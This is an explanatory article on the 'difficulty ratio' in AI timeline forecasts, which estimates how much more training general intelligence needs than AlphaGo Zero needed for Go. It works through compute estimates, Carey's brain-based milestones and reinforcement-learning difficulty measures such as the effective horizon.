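# How much harder than Go is the real world? The difficulty ratio in AI timeline forecasts

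## From a game-playing program to a forecast of general AI

In some forecasts of artificial intelligence, the difficulty ratio is how many times more training a system would need for real-world tasks in general than a program needed to master one game, usually the board game Go. A forecaster can multiply the known cost of the Go program by this ratio and estimate the year when somebody could afford the result. The name comes from a 2018 model by the Median Group, a research group. Carey (2018) discussed the same quantity in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, and later forecasts include it under other names.

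These forecasts try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Definitions vary widely. Here AGI means a single AI system that can learn to solve about as wide a range of problems as an adult human can, which is close to Carey's benchmark of an eighteen-year-old. A forecaster who sets a harder target, such as a system that outperforms the best professionals in every field, should expect a larger ratio.

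### Learning by playing

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system by letting it act and rewarding good results. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. The program that chooses the moves is the *agent*. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts in, which in Go is the board, the rules and the opponent. Placing a stone or passing is an *action*. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An *episode* is one complete run, which in Go is one game. In *self-play* the program plays both sides, so it always has an opponent of its own strength.

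In October 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. The paper describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random moves and had no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. Its core is a neural network, a very large formula whose settings change during training. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

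Before each move, a search procedure runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using the network to select which continuations to follow and to evaluate the positions they lead to. The search usually finds a stronger move than the network would have picked alone, so training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. Training also brings the network's predictions of the winner closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

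There are two ways to measure how much training this takes. One is to count *samples*, the units of experience used in training, such as games, video frames or attempted tasks. The other is to measure *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations performed during training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large, and often so uncertain, that forecasters talk in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. A million is three orders of magnitude more than a thousand.

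The number of samples a program trains on can be a poor guide to how much compute it uses. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in the shorter of its two training runs. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) assumes an average of 211 moves a game, which gives about a billion moves. At 1,600 simulations a move, the network had to evaluate roughly 1.7 trillion positions, more than a thousand for every position used to train it. A less compute-intensive search would have greatly reduced the total compute without reducing the number of games. A difficulty ratio in samples is therefore different from one in compute, and a forecaster has to specify which one they are using.

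### What DeepMind's programs learned, and from how much

The first of DeepMind's well-known RL systems learned Atari video games from the screen image and the score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an early version that played seven games after 10 million frames of training. The 2015 version was trained on 49 games, with 50 million frames for each. Because the program saw only every fourth screen image, those 50 million frames cover about 38 days of play. DeepMind used the same network design and learning settings for every game but trained a separate network for each, so a network that had learned Breakout could not play Pong.

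Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* rates the 2015 system on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. The system's overall level was comparable to the tester's, but it varied from game to game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a few Atari games were hard to play well, and reports that a 2020 system succeeded across 57 Atari games.

DeepMind published AlphaGo in 2016. It first trained one of the program's networks to predict expert moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between highly ranked human players on an online Go server. That network then improved through reinforcement learning by playing against itself. A separate network learned to predict the winner of self-play games. One version of AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles,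 in March 2016.

Carey counts only the human games in AlphaGo's training and concludes that it needed an order of magnitude fewer games than AlphaGo Zero. But Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reports that AlphaGo also played 30 million training games over several months. With those included, AlphaGo used about six times as many games as AlphaGo Zero's shorter run. Human games and self-play games may not be equivalent samples, however, since an expert's move reflects the expert's years of practice.

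Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero did not train on human games. DeepMind trained it from scratch twice, and the two runs differ in more than length. The table's rental prices come from *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, which assumes Google's public rate of $6.50 per chip-hour. The rest of the table comes from Silver and colleagues.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | about 3 days | about 40 days |
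| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Network depth | 20 blocks of layers | 40 blocks of layers |
| Updates to the network (2,048 positions each) | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match result | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| Estimated chip rental | $3.0 million | $35.4 million |

AlphaGo Master was a later program that still used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

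### Which run does the compute figure describe?

Forecasts that start from Go mostly rely on one estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute. The estimate comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis of the largest training runs since 2012, in which AlphaGo Zero is at the top of the chart. Carey puts the figure at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for one day, or about 10^20 operations, so the total is roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI either counted the operations directly or worked from the number of chips, the training time and an assumed rate of use, and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. It does not specify which of AlphaGo Zero's two training runs it counted.

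OpenAI's estimate was probably for the longer of AlphaGo Zero's two training runs. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI and reused its estimates, put AlphaGo Zero's total compute at 4.4 times that of its successor, AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero's longer run had 3.1 million updates, which is also 4.4 times the 700,000 in both its shorter run and AlphaZero's training. The exact match may be a coincidence, because self-play used far more compute than the updates did, but a total several times AlphaZero's is hard to reconcile with the shorter run. This is still an inference, because OpenAI's own text does not settle which run it used.

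The longer run used about six times as many games and a network twice as deep, so it should have taken around twelve times the compute. If 1,860 petaflop/s-days is the figure for the longer run, the shorter one took roughly 160.

The figures also depend on what counts as mastery. After 36 hours of training, about halfway through the shorter run, AlphaGo Zero overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. Carey takes his sample count of 2.5 million games from that point, but the compute used by then would be nearer 80 petaflop/s-days than 1,860. His essay uses the 2.5 million games and the 1,860 petaflop/s-days for separate purposes, and a reader who combined them would overstate the compute per game by more than an order of magnitude.

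### From the game to the date

The forecast itself takes three steps:

1. Find out what it cost to master the game.
2. Multiply that cost by the difficulty ratio, to get the cost of AGI.
3. Compare the product with the largest training run that anyone can afford, and work out from the growth of such runs when they will reach it.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs 1,000 times as much compute as the Go program and that the largest affordable run grows tenfold each year. AGI then becomes affordable three years after the Go program. If the ratio is a million, the wait is six years. If growth slows to tenfold every three years, the waits become nine and eighteen years.

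Other people can count the operations in DeepMind's training, so the compute used to learn Go is known, give or take the confusion over the two runs. But the count depends on the method as well as the game. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level with 8 times less compute about a year later. Their estimate combines the 4.4-fold saving with AlphaZero drawing level after 390,000 of its 700,000 updates. In the interview *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the speaker credits KataGo, an open-source program of 2020, with a 40-fold cut in the compute needed to train a very strong Go player from nothing, though he is not certain whether KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero. A forecaster therefore has to pick a program and a year, after which the remaining error is modest.

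Forecasts of compute growth can also be checked against data. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold each year. That rate did not hold over the next few years. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, which uses a database of training runs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models above 10^23 FLOP, and the next model at a similar scale, Google's Meena, appeared only in 2020. Had the earlier trend continued, the record would have been more than a hundred times higher by then. A forecaster can therefore get the growth rate badly wrong, but new training runs each year will reveal the error.

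Nothing comparable exists for the difficulty ratio, because nobody has trained an AGI whose compute could be compared with that of a Go program. Even two games are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown suggest that simply scaling up the Atari system until it played Go at AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more. That is a guess, but if it is anywhere near right, the extra compute needed for a harder task depends heavily on the learning method.

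Carey expected AGI to need more training examples than Go, because a wider range of tasks involves more dependencies and a more complex link between actions and results. The real world also lacks Go's exact rules and clear winner. But an AGI might need less training if it could start with some knowledge, since AlphaGo Zero started with none. Carey guessed that AGI could arrive either before or after computers can run a brain-sized model through as much play as AlphaGo Zero had.

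## The 2018 estimates that introduced the ratio

The Median Group built its 2018 model, *Feasibility of Training an AGI using Deep Reinforcement Learning: A Very Rough Estimate*, after someone showed the group a scenario in which deep reinforcement learning (RL with a many-layered neural network as the agent) produces AGI in the near future. The group found the approach surprising and wanted to see whether it was feasible. It published its notebook and data, so readers who disagreed with a quantity could change it.

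One of those quantities is how much harder real life is than AlphaGo. It is hard to estimate, and the model's result depends on it to some extent. In his notes, Carey cites the model for the figure of 2.5 million games that AlphaGo Zero played before it became superhuman. He also likens the model's "Difficulty ratio" to his own point that general intelligence should take more training examples than Go, which suggests that the original ratio compared samples rather than compute. Carey never gives the ratio a value.

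The Median Group also built a timelines model that leaves compute out. The group listed the major technical insights in the history of AI, and the user guesses what percentage of all the discoveries people have already made. The model then calculates how long the rest will take. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the reasoning behind it, that progress comes from insights that improve AI without using more resources, and that more computing power will not be enough by itself. If that is right, a compute forecast gives a date by which somebody could pay for the computing power for AGI, even if nobody knows how to build it. But the insights model also needs a number that nobody can measure, because nobody can count future discoveries.

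### Eighteen years of childhood and 285 years of Go

Carey wanted to know how long the growth in training compute could last and which interesting levels, which he called milestones, it would pass. He was not trying to estimate the ratio, but two of his milestones supply the other numbers needed to calculate a difficulty ratio.

The first is the compute it would take to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. An AI with that much compute, a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, and similar built-in knowledge and data should be able to learn to solve about as wide a range of problems as an eighteen-year-old can. This conclusion depends mostly on the condition about the algorithm, because nobody in 2018 had a general learning algorithm that came close to a child's.

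Carey puts the brain at 10^18 operations a second, the median of the estimates collected by AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, so the childhood takes 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 6.6 million petaflop/s-days.

He also tries to derive the 10^18 from neurons, but his numbers give 1.2 × 10^17, about eight times less. He assumes 10^11 neurons and simulates each with a Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour and needs 1.2 million operations for each second of activity. The median does not depend on this calculation, but anyone who trusts the neuron count more than the median would have to lower both milestones by the same factor.

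Carey's second milestone answers the objection that AI systems learn more slowly than people. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 2.5 million practice games took an hour, they would add up to 285 years of continuous play. Running a simulated brain for that long takes 9 × 10^27 FLOP, sixteen times as much as simulating a childhood. The hour per game is a convenient guess. Professional tournament games often last several hours, and at four hours each the total would be 1,140 years.

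The difficulty ratio, D, multiplies this second figure:

> required compute = brain FLOP/s × seconds of play × D

In this formula, D is a ratio of experience. Setting it to 1 means that a brain-sized system could learn everything an adult can do from no more experience than AlphaGo Zero needed for Go. People learn from less than that, so the assumption is less optimistic than it looks. Eighteen years is about a sixteenth of 285, so the childhood milestone is the same formula with D at 0.06. Anyone who expects machines to learn as efficiently as children is in effect using a difficulty ratio well below 1.

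Even when D is 1, the formula gives a compute requirement of 104 million petaflop/s-days, which is 56,000 times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. The 2.5 million games themselves probably used only about 80 petaflop/s-days, which would make the multiple about 1.3 million. All of this increase comes from replacing AlphaGo Zero's network and search with a simulated brain, because a D of 1 assumes that the real world is no harder than Go.

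The formula also assumes that a brain-sized system would need as many games as AlphaGo Zero did, which there is little reason to expect. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* presumes that the brain runs a fundamentally different learning algorithm from a deep neural network. If so, findings about how much data a neural network of a given size needs may not apply to a system that learns as a brain does.

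The formula also omits time. AlphaGo Zero played 2.5 million games in about 36 hours, roughly 70,000 times faster than playing them one after another at an hour each, because a computer can simulate Go as fast as it can calculate the moves. Most of what adults learn has no such simulator, so a system might have enough compute and still lack experience.

### Who could pay for it

Carey compared these totals with what a rich company or government might spend. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. The final run alone would have cost $35 million at Google's public prices, but he guessed that the company's internal costs were about a tenth of that. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, though other projects used it too.

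Carey set the upper limit on spending at $20 billion for a company, about what Amazon or Google each spent on research and development in a year. For the US government, he set it at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share that went to the Manhattan Project. The price of computation had been falling tenfold every four to twelve years, much more slowly than training runs were growing, so the cost of training runs had to rise almost as fast as their size. He concluded that a company could keep up with the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for five to six. Special hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years.

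Carey calculates that compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years, but then mistakenly uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. With this corrected, a company hits its limit after 3.5 to 4.2 years and the government after 4.5 to 5.5. The correction changes the results by only a few months, but it matters for the Go-based milestone, which falls very close to these limits.

On Carey's trend, the largest training run would reach the childhood milestone after 3.4 years and the Go-based one after 4.6. Reaching the childhood milestone would then cost between $5 billion and $18 billion, depending on how fast hardware got cheaper, which is within his limit for a company. Reaching the Go-based milestone, at 285 years, would cost between $40 billion and $230 billion. Under his assumptions, no company could pay for that, and the government could only if hardware prices fell fairly quickly.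 A difficulty ratio of ten would have pushed the cost past even the government's limit, and each further factor of ten would then be possible only once hardware got cheaper.

### How much of the brain to count

Everything so far depends on the estimate that the brain performs 10^18 operations a second, which is extremely uncertain. The estimates in AI Impacts' collection range from 3 × 10^13, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, to 10^25, for a simulation of the brain's metabolome (all the small molecules in its chemistry). The table applies both of Carey's milestones to these figures and adds a lower-end estimate by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. For comparison, training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

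| Brain estimate | FLOP per second | 18 years of childhood (FLOP) | 285 years of Go, D = 1 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Median used by Carey | 10^18 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^33 | 9 × 10^34 |

The high figures are estimates for simulating the brain as a physical object, at whatever level of detail the modeller picks. Moravec and Kurzweil got the low figures by taking a part of the brain that does a known job, such as vision, comparing it with a computer system that does something similar, and scaling up. Their approach looks more relevant to forecasting AI, since an AI only has to match the brain's thinking, not its chemistry. Carey accepts much of this. He says that simulating a brain may be an inefficient way to capture its computing function, and that his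 milestones might therefore be too high by one or more orders of magnitude. Using Kurzweil's figure lowers both milestones by two orders of magnitude.

The low figures have a different problem. By Moravec's estimate, a human brain does about a ninth as much computation in eighteen years as DeepMind used to train AlphaGo Zero. If Carey's conditions held, DeepMind could have trained the equivalent of a young adult with less compute than it used on Go. Nobody had done anything like this, so either the estimate is too low or at least one of the conditions fails, most likely the one about the learning algorithm.

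Ajeya Cotra met the same difficulty in her 2020 forecast, which included a "lifetime anchor" of 10^15 operations a second for about thirty years, or 10^24 FLOP. She gave it a weight of only 5%, partly because its compute estimate seemed too low, according to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. Even with a median about three orders of magnitude above one human lifetime, the anchor implied a substantial chance that somebody could already have trained a transformative model, roughly one that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That objection is good if the algorithms of the day were close to good enough, but much weaker if the brain's algorithm is of a different kind, because then the low figure could be correct but useless until somebody discovers that algorithm.

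A comparison with animals supports the same conclusion. By a rough neuron count, AlphaZero is about the size of a blackbird's brain, but it only plays board games, while a blackbird finds food, escapes cats and raises chicks. If the count is even roughly right, adding compute to reach the size of a human brain would not by itself produce anything like human abilities. The comparison is not entirely fair, because AlphaZero is better than any human at the few things it does, and the blackbird is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

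The difficulty ratio has no meaning until the brain estimate is fixed. Moravec's estimate with D at about 33,000 gives the same total as the median estimate with D at 1. Two forecasters could therefore agree exactly about how much compute AGI needs while disagreeing by more than four orders of magnitude about how much harder the real world is than Go. In this version of the forecast, the brain estimates alone span more than eleven orders of magnitude, so the difficulty ratio would need a very wide range to be the main source of uncertainty. Ruling out the metabolome and similar estimates narrows that span a lot.

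### Is the Go-based milestone too easy or too hard?

Carey thinks AGI will take more than the Go-based milestone because it has to learn a wider range of tasks. This supports a D above one but does not establish how far above. He suggests that researchers could look at how many samples AI systems had needed for problems they had already solved, and extrapolate according to how much more complicated general intelligence seems. The extrapolation would still rely on somebody's sense of how complicated general intelligence is, but the data would at least show how fast the need for samples rises from one solved problem to the next.

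On the other side, he gives two reasons. The first, that brain simulation is wasteful, lowers the brain figure but not D. The second, prior knowledge, lowers D, and his evidence for the size of that effect is the tenfold saving in games that he credits to the original AlphaGo.

The evidence doesn't support his claim, because he left out the games AlphaGo played against itself. The passage he quotes from DeepMind's 2016 paper gives 10,000 batches of 128 such games, or 1.28 million. Adding the human games brings the total to 1.44 million, a little over half of AlphaGo Zero's 2.5 million. That total still excludes the games used to train the network that predicted the winner.

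This example therefore doesn't support the tenfold saving, and Carey offers no other number for how much an AGI could save by starting with some knowledge. Prior knowledge could still help. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero also differed in their networks and in how they used search during training, so the number of games each one played doesn't show how much the human games helped.

He leaves the question open, which seems right given the evidence he had, but he adds a cruder test that does not rely on comparisons with brains or games. It compares the gap between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, whose training used 300,000 times as much compute, with the gap between AlphaGo Zero and AGI. He argues that anyone who thinks the second gap is larger should also think that AGI was more than six years away in 2018.

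Carey lets the reader measure the gap in capabilities, compute, research, or some mixture of them. If the reader uses compute alone, the test is whether the difficulty ratio in compute is more than 300,000. With Carey's median estimate for the brain, that corresponds to a D of only about five in experience. Most people who consider the real world much harder than Go would probably put D higher than that, but the test doesn't help them decide how much higher.

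### What came before the first game

The third milestone is far larger than the other two. Carey takes it from a 2012 calculation by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who asked how much computation it would take to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. They start with about 10^19 insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gives 10^24 neurons alive at once. They multiply this by ten to cover small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. The simulation would run these 10^25 neurons for a billion years, at between 1 and 10^10 operations per neuron per second.

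The total is between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The largest training run that Carey could imagine within about ten years, with government money and much cheaper hardware, was around 5 × 10^33 FLOP. That is tens of millions of times too small, even if simulating neurons takes as little compute as Shulman and Bostrom allow.

Carey did not think AGI would need anything like this, since human designers can supply the learning algorithm, whereas evolution had to find one by trial and error. But his other two milestones, 18 years and 285 years, may be too low because they count only the equivalent of a lifetime's learning and leave out the equivalent of evolution. AlphaGo Zero's three days of training, from random moves to superhuman play, correspond to one person's lifetime of learning. The choice of network, the learning settings and the way the search feeds back into training correspond to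 evolution, and DeepMind had made those choices before the first game. Researchers often make such choices by training many versions and keeping what works, which can use more compute than the final run.

For AlphaGo Zero, the omission may have been small. Carey estimates $3 million for the final run and $3 million to $10 million for the whole project, so the preliminary experiments would have at most roughly tripled the cost. But that estimate excludes the earlier AlphaGo programs and the decades of neural network research that DeepMind could draw on for free. Much of that research was human thinking, which FLOP counts don't include.

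A forecast of when the first AGI will arrive has to include whatever remains of the search for the right algorithm. A difficulty ratio that compares one finished training run with another leaves this search out. Once somebody has found the algorithm, every later system can reuse it, whereas each new human has to spend eighteen years growing up. This is a good reason to expect AGI to become much easier to build after the first one.

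The evolution milestone gives a very loose upper limit. Most of the neurons it counts belonged to insects and other animals that were not human ancestors, and a sensible search would not simulate them. Shulman and Bostrom thought a clever search might have to cut the computation by as much as thirty orders of magnitude before the approach became practical. Even their least demanding version needs over thirteen orders of magnitude more compute than 285 years of Go at the median brain estimate. Where AGI falls in that gap depends largely on how much of the search human designers can skip, and Carey's judgement that they can skip nearly all of it is a guess.

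## What "harder" can mean for a learning system

A difficulty ratio reduces all the differences between Go and the real world to one number. To estimate it, a forecaster first has to choose a measure of difficulty, such as how many situations can arise, how much the environment helps the learner, how far ahead the learner has to look, or how hard experts think the tasks are. Which of two tasks is harder often depends on the measure.

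### Counting positions

The simplest measure of difficulty is the size of the *state space*, the number of situations that can arise. A Go board has 361 points, and each can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. The rules forbid some of these, but the total is still enormous. One could try to make a similar count for the real world and divide it by Go's.

But a trivial game can have a huge state space. Suppose two players each place 100 stones on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 points and score a point for every stone they place on the left half. This game has about 10^884 possible final positions, hundreds of orders of magnitude more than Go, yet anyone can master it in a minute. The right response is the same in nearly all positions, so a learner doesn't have to tell them apart.

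Poker is a much smaller game than Go, but its hidden cards make it hard in a way that Go isn't. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has two hidden cards, and both share five cards that lie face up on the table. Those nine cards have about 2.8 trillion combinations. Even counting the betting, a version with fixed bet sizes has around 150 orders of magnitude fewer situations than Go. But because the opponent can't see a player's cards, the value of a bet depends on what the opponent believes. A player who only bets on strong hands is easy to read, so a program has to learn how often to bluff. AlphaGo Zero's search starts from a position that both players can see, so it would need major changes to play poker.

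The number of possible actions can mislead in the same way. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, point out that millions of related actions are much easier to learn than a couple hundred unrelated ones, because a learner has to try each unrelated action separately.

Experiments also show that a task's size is a weak guide to its difficulty. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained two RL algorithms to control simulated bodies in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. A four-legged robot has 78 sensor readings and 12 controls, while a simpler walker has 18 and 6, yet the algorithms took less training to walk with the four-legged robot because it is more stable. Adding meaningless sensor readings sometimes slowed learning, but only slightly. Size still mattered somewhat, since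 a pole on a cart, with five readings and one control, took much less training than a humanoid.

The most direct test of difficulty measures is in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023), which compared several of them on 155 game environments. One measure multiplies the number of states by the number of actions and the length of an episode. Its rank correlation with the amount of training that PPO, a popular RL algorithm, needed was only 0.26. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranked the games in exactly the right order, and 0 would mean that it was no help.

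### What Go gives a learner for free

Go is also an unusually convenient place to learn. The table lists seven advantages that it offers and many real tasks don't.

| | Go | Many real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Exact and known in advance | Partly unknown, and liable to change as equipment wears out |
| Simulator | Plays games far faster than people can | Often missing, so experience comes at the speed of the real system |
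| Information | The whole board is visible | Important facts are out of sight, such as what a customer is thinking |
| Resets | A new game costs almost nothing | A mistake can break equipment or hurt somebody |
| Score | A win or a loss | Several conflicting goals, or no written goal at all |
| Opponent | Self-play always provides an equal | Usually nothing that gets harder as the learner improves |
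| Timing | The board waits for each move | Events continue while the system calculates |

AlphaGo Zero's search depends on the first of these, because it uses the rules to work out what the board will look like after any sequence of moves. Demis Hassabis told VentureBeat at a conference in December 2018 that board games are fairly easy in some ways because their *transition model*, the rule for how one state leads to the next, is precise and easy to learn. He said the real world is much trickier, but that a system that plans needs some model of it. His remarks appear in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*.

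The lack of a simulator can matter even more. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester give two examples. Cooling plants in data centres are too complex to model properly, and robots that assemble arbitrary objects face too many variations to model each one. In such cases a learner has to practise on the real system, where one step can take from an hour to several months. At one action an hour, a learner running a single cooling plant would need more than 100,000 years to match the billion or so moves of AlphaGo Zero's shorter training run.

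A compute forecast doesn't include this waiting, so a forecaster could be right about the difficulty ratio in compute and still be wrong about the date by decades. Hidden information, by contrast, usually does increase the compute needed, because the learner needs more samples.

The timing problem exists even in video games. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises a talk in which the game programmer John Carmack argued that AI research had become too comfortable with simulations that are in effect turn-based. His company built a robot that plays a real Atari console using a camera and a robotic joystick. DeepMind's program learned the same game in a simulator that pauses until the program has chosen its action, whereas the console keeps running while the robot decides. The robot also has to cope with anything that goes wrong between the camera and the joystick.

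Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues measured the effect of removing some of these advantages. They kept the same four simulated bodies and the same goals, but delayed the learner's observations, actions and rewards, added random noise, made sensors freeze or drop out, and varied the bodies' physical properties. In the easiest combined setting, observations and actions were three time steps late and each sensor fault had a 1% chance of occurring. The table shows the average score of D4PG, the better of the two algorithms in most of these tests, near the end of 30,000 training episodes.

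| Conditions | Pole on a cart | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy complications | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

Each easy complication alone had left the algorithms close to their best performance, but the combination reduced it sharply. If ten complications each lowered the score by 5% and did not interact, the humanoid should have kept about 60% of its original score, but it kept 11%. A forecaster therefore can't safely estimate a separate penalty for each missing advantage and multiply them together.

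These results don't provide a difficulty ratio, however, because the researchers measured how well the algorithms performed after a fixed amount of training, not how much more training they would have needed to perform as well as before. The algorithms were also not designed for these conditions. A better-suited algorithm might need only slightly more training than before, while D4PG might never learn to make the humanoid walk, which would make its ratio infinite.

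### How far ahead a learner has to look

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan wanted a measure of difficulty that predicts when deep reinforcement learning will work. They started from the surprising finding that in about two-thirds of their 155 environments, a learner could find the best action by assuming that it would act at random for the rest of the game. It only had to try each action, finish the game many times with random moves, and pick the action with the highest average score. Researchers call each random ending a *play-out*.

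This fails when a good action only pays off if the right actions follow it, because random moves will usually miss them. The learner then has to examine longer sequences of actions before switching to random ones. Laidlaw and his colleagues turned this into an algorithm with three steps:

1. From the current position, try every possible sequence of *k* actions.
2. After each sequence, finish the game at random, repeat this *m* times, and average the scores.
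3. Take the first action of the best sequence, then start again from the new position.

If there are *A* actions to choose from at each step, the *effective horizon* is:

> H = k + log_A(m)

Here *m* is the smallest number of play-outs that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best strategy, and *k* is the depth that makes H smallest. For a game of *T* steps with A available actions, the algorithm needs T² × A^H steps of training, so each extra unit of H multiplies the training by A. H differs from Ajeya Cotra's similarly named "effective horizon length", which concerns how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system helped.

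Games of the same size can have very different values of H. Suppose, for example, that a game lasts ten moves and offers four choices at each. The table gives four ways to score it. Three are close to examples from Laidlaw and his colleagues, and the fourth, the sacrifice, is added here.

| How the game scores | k | m | H | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Staircase:* one point per correct move, until the first mistake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 400 |
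| *Late staircase:* the same points, but all paid at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 400 |
| *Sacrifice:* a safe first move earns 3 points, while a bold one earns 4 if the right move follows and 0 otherwise | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1,600 |
| *Combination lock:* one point for a single correct sequence of ten moves | 1 | about 260,000 | about 10 | about 100 million |

In the staircase, a correct first move always earns at least one point and a wrong one earns nothing, so one play-out for each move is enough to tell which is correct. Awarding all the points at the end makes no difference, because the learner compares total scores.

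In the sacrifice, a learner that plays randomly after the bold move finds the right follow-up only a quarter of the time, so the bold move averages 1 point and looks worse than the safe one. The learner has to try all sixteen two-move sequences to see that the bold move is better.

The combination lock gives no feedback until every move is correct. After the right first move, a random play-out succeeds about once in 260,000 attempts, so the learner might as well try all million or so combinations.

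Real games are usually much closer to the staircase than to the lock. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions available, H is at most 10.2. In the worst case, a game of that length would need about 10^25 steps of training, but PPO and another deep RL algorithm, DQN, each solved it in under 1.5 million. With H at 10.2, the formula gives about 180 million steps, which is too high by a factor of roughly a hundred, while the worst-case figure is too high by a factor of many trillions.

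### How well the effective horizon predicts success

The 155 environments are 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a collection of computer-generated games, and 33 small grid worlds. PPO found the best strategy in 77% of the environments where choosing actions by random play-outs works without extra lookahead, and in only 29% of the rest.

The effective horizon also did well at ranking the environments that the algorithms solved by how much training they needed, with a correlation of 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. The training one algorithm needed predicts the training the other needed about as well. For each algorithm, the effective horizon also correctly predicted 86% of the time whether it would succeed within five million steps. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN, so the improvement is large for PPO and more modest for DQN.

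The effective horizon is less good at predicting the actual amount of training. Its typical error was a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. The formula based on the number of states had smaller errors, 20 and 31, even though it ranked the games badly. A forecaster who calculated a difficulty ratio from the effective horizon could easily be out by one or two orders of magnitude, even for simple games.

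The environments were also deterministic, so the same action in the same position always had the same result. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added randomness by giving the previous action a 25% chance of repeating at each step. In more than half of these environments, a learner could still get close to the best score using random play-outs with no extra lookahead. The paper also introduced an algorithm that explores at random and looks only a few steps ahead. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. This suggests that PPO and DQN succeed for much the same reason as this algorithm does. However, repeated actions are a mild form of randomness compared with most of what happens outside a game.

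Nobody can yet calculate the effective horizon of an open-ended task such as running a small business, because the calculation needs a complete table of the states, the result of each action and the reward. Laidlaw and his colleagues had to shorten some games to keep these tables manageable, and they could not build them for full-length Atari games. A business has no such table. Its owner can't replay the same week many times to see what would have happened, and there may be no agreed way to score the results.

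The effective horizon also leaves out *generalisation*, the ability to apply what worked in one situation to similar ones. This omission may matter little in a short Atari game, but it is serious for a measure of general intelligence. Someone who has learned one spreadsheet program can pick up another in an afternoon, so any useful estimate of how hard office work is to learn has to account for generalisation.

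### Whether the environment rewards general intelligence

So far the difficulty ratio has seemed to measure how much training a system needs in a given environment. Some AI researchers worry, more fundamentally, that most environments may never produce general intelligence, however long the training lasts. If so, the main bottleneck could be finding an environment that does.

Their argument starts from the history of AI. People once thought a program would need something like general intelligence to play chess well, and later had similar hopes for Go and StarCraft. Each time, training produced a system that was excellent at one game and useless at everything else. Neural networks learn what their training rewards, and a player can win at Go without knowing anything about cooking or contract law. On this view, multiplying AlphaGo Zero's training by a million would only produce a better Go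 player.

Humans became generally intelligent in an environment that nobody designed for that purpose, but this may be only weak evidence about how rare such environments are. Only intelligent creatures could ask the question, and they would find themselves in a suitable environment even if almost none existed.

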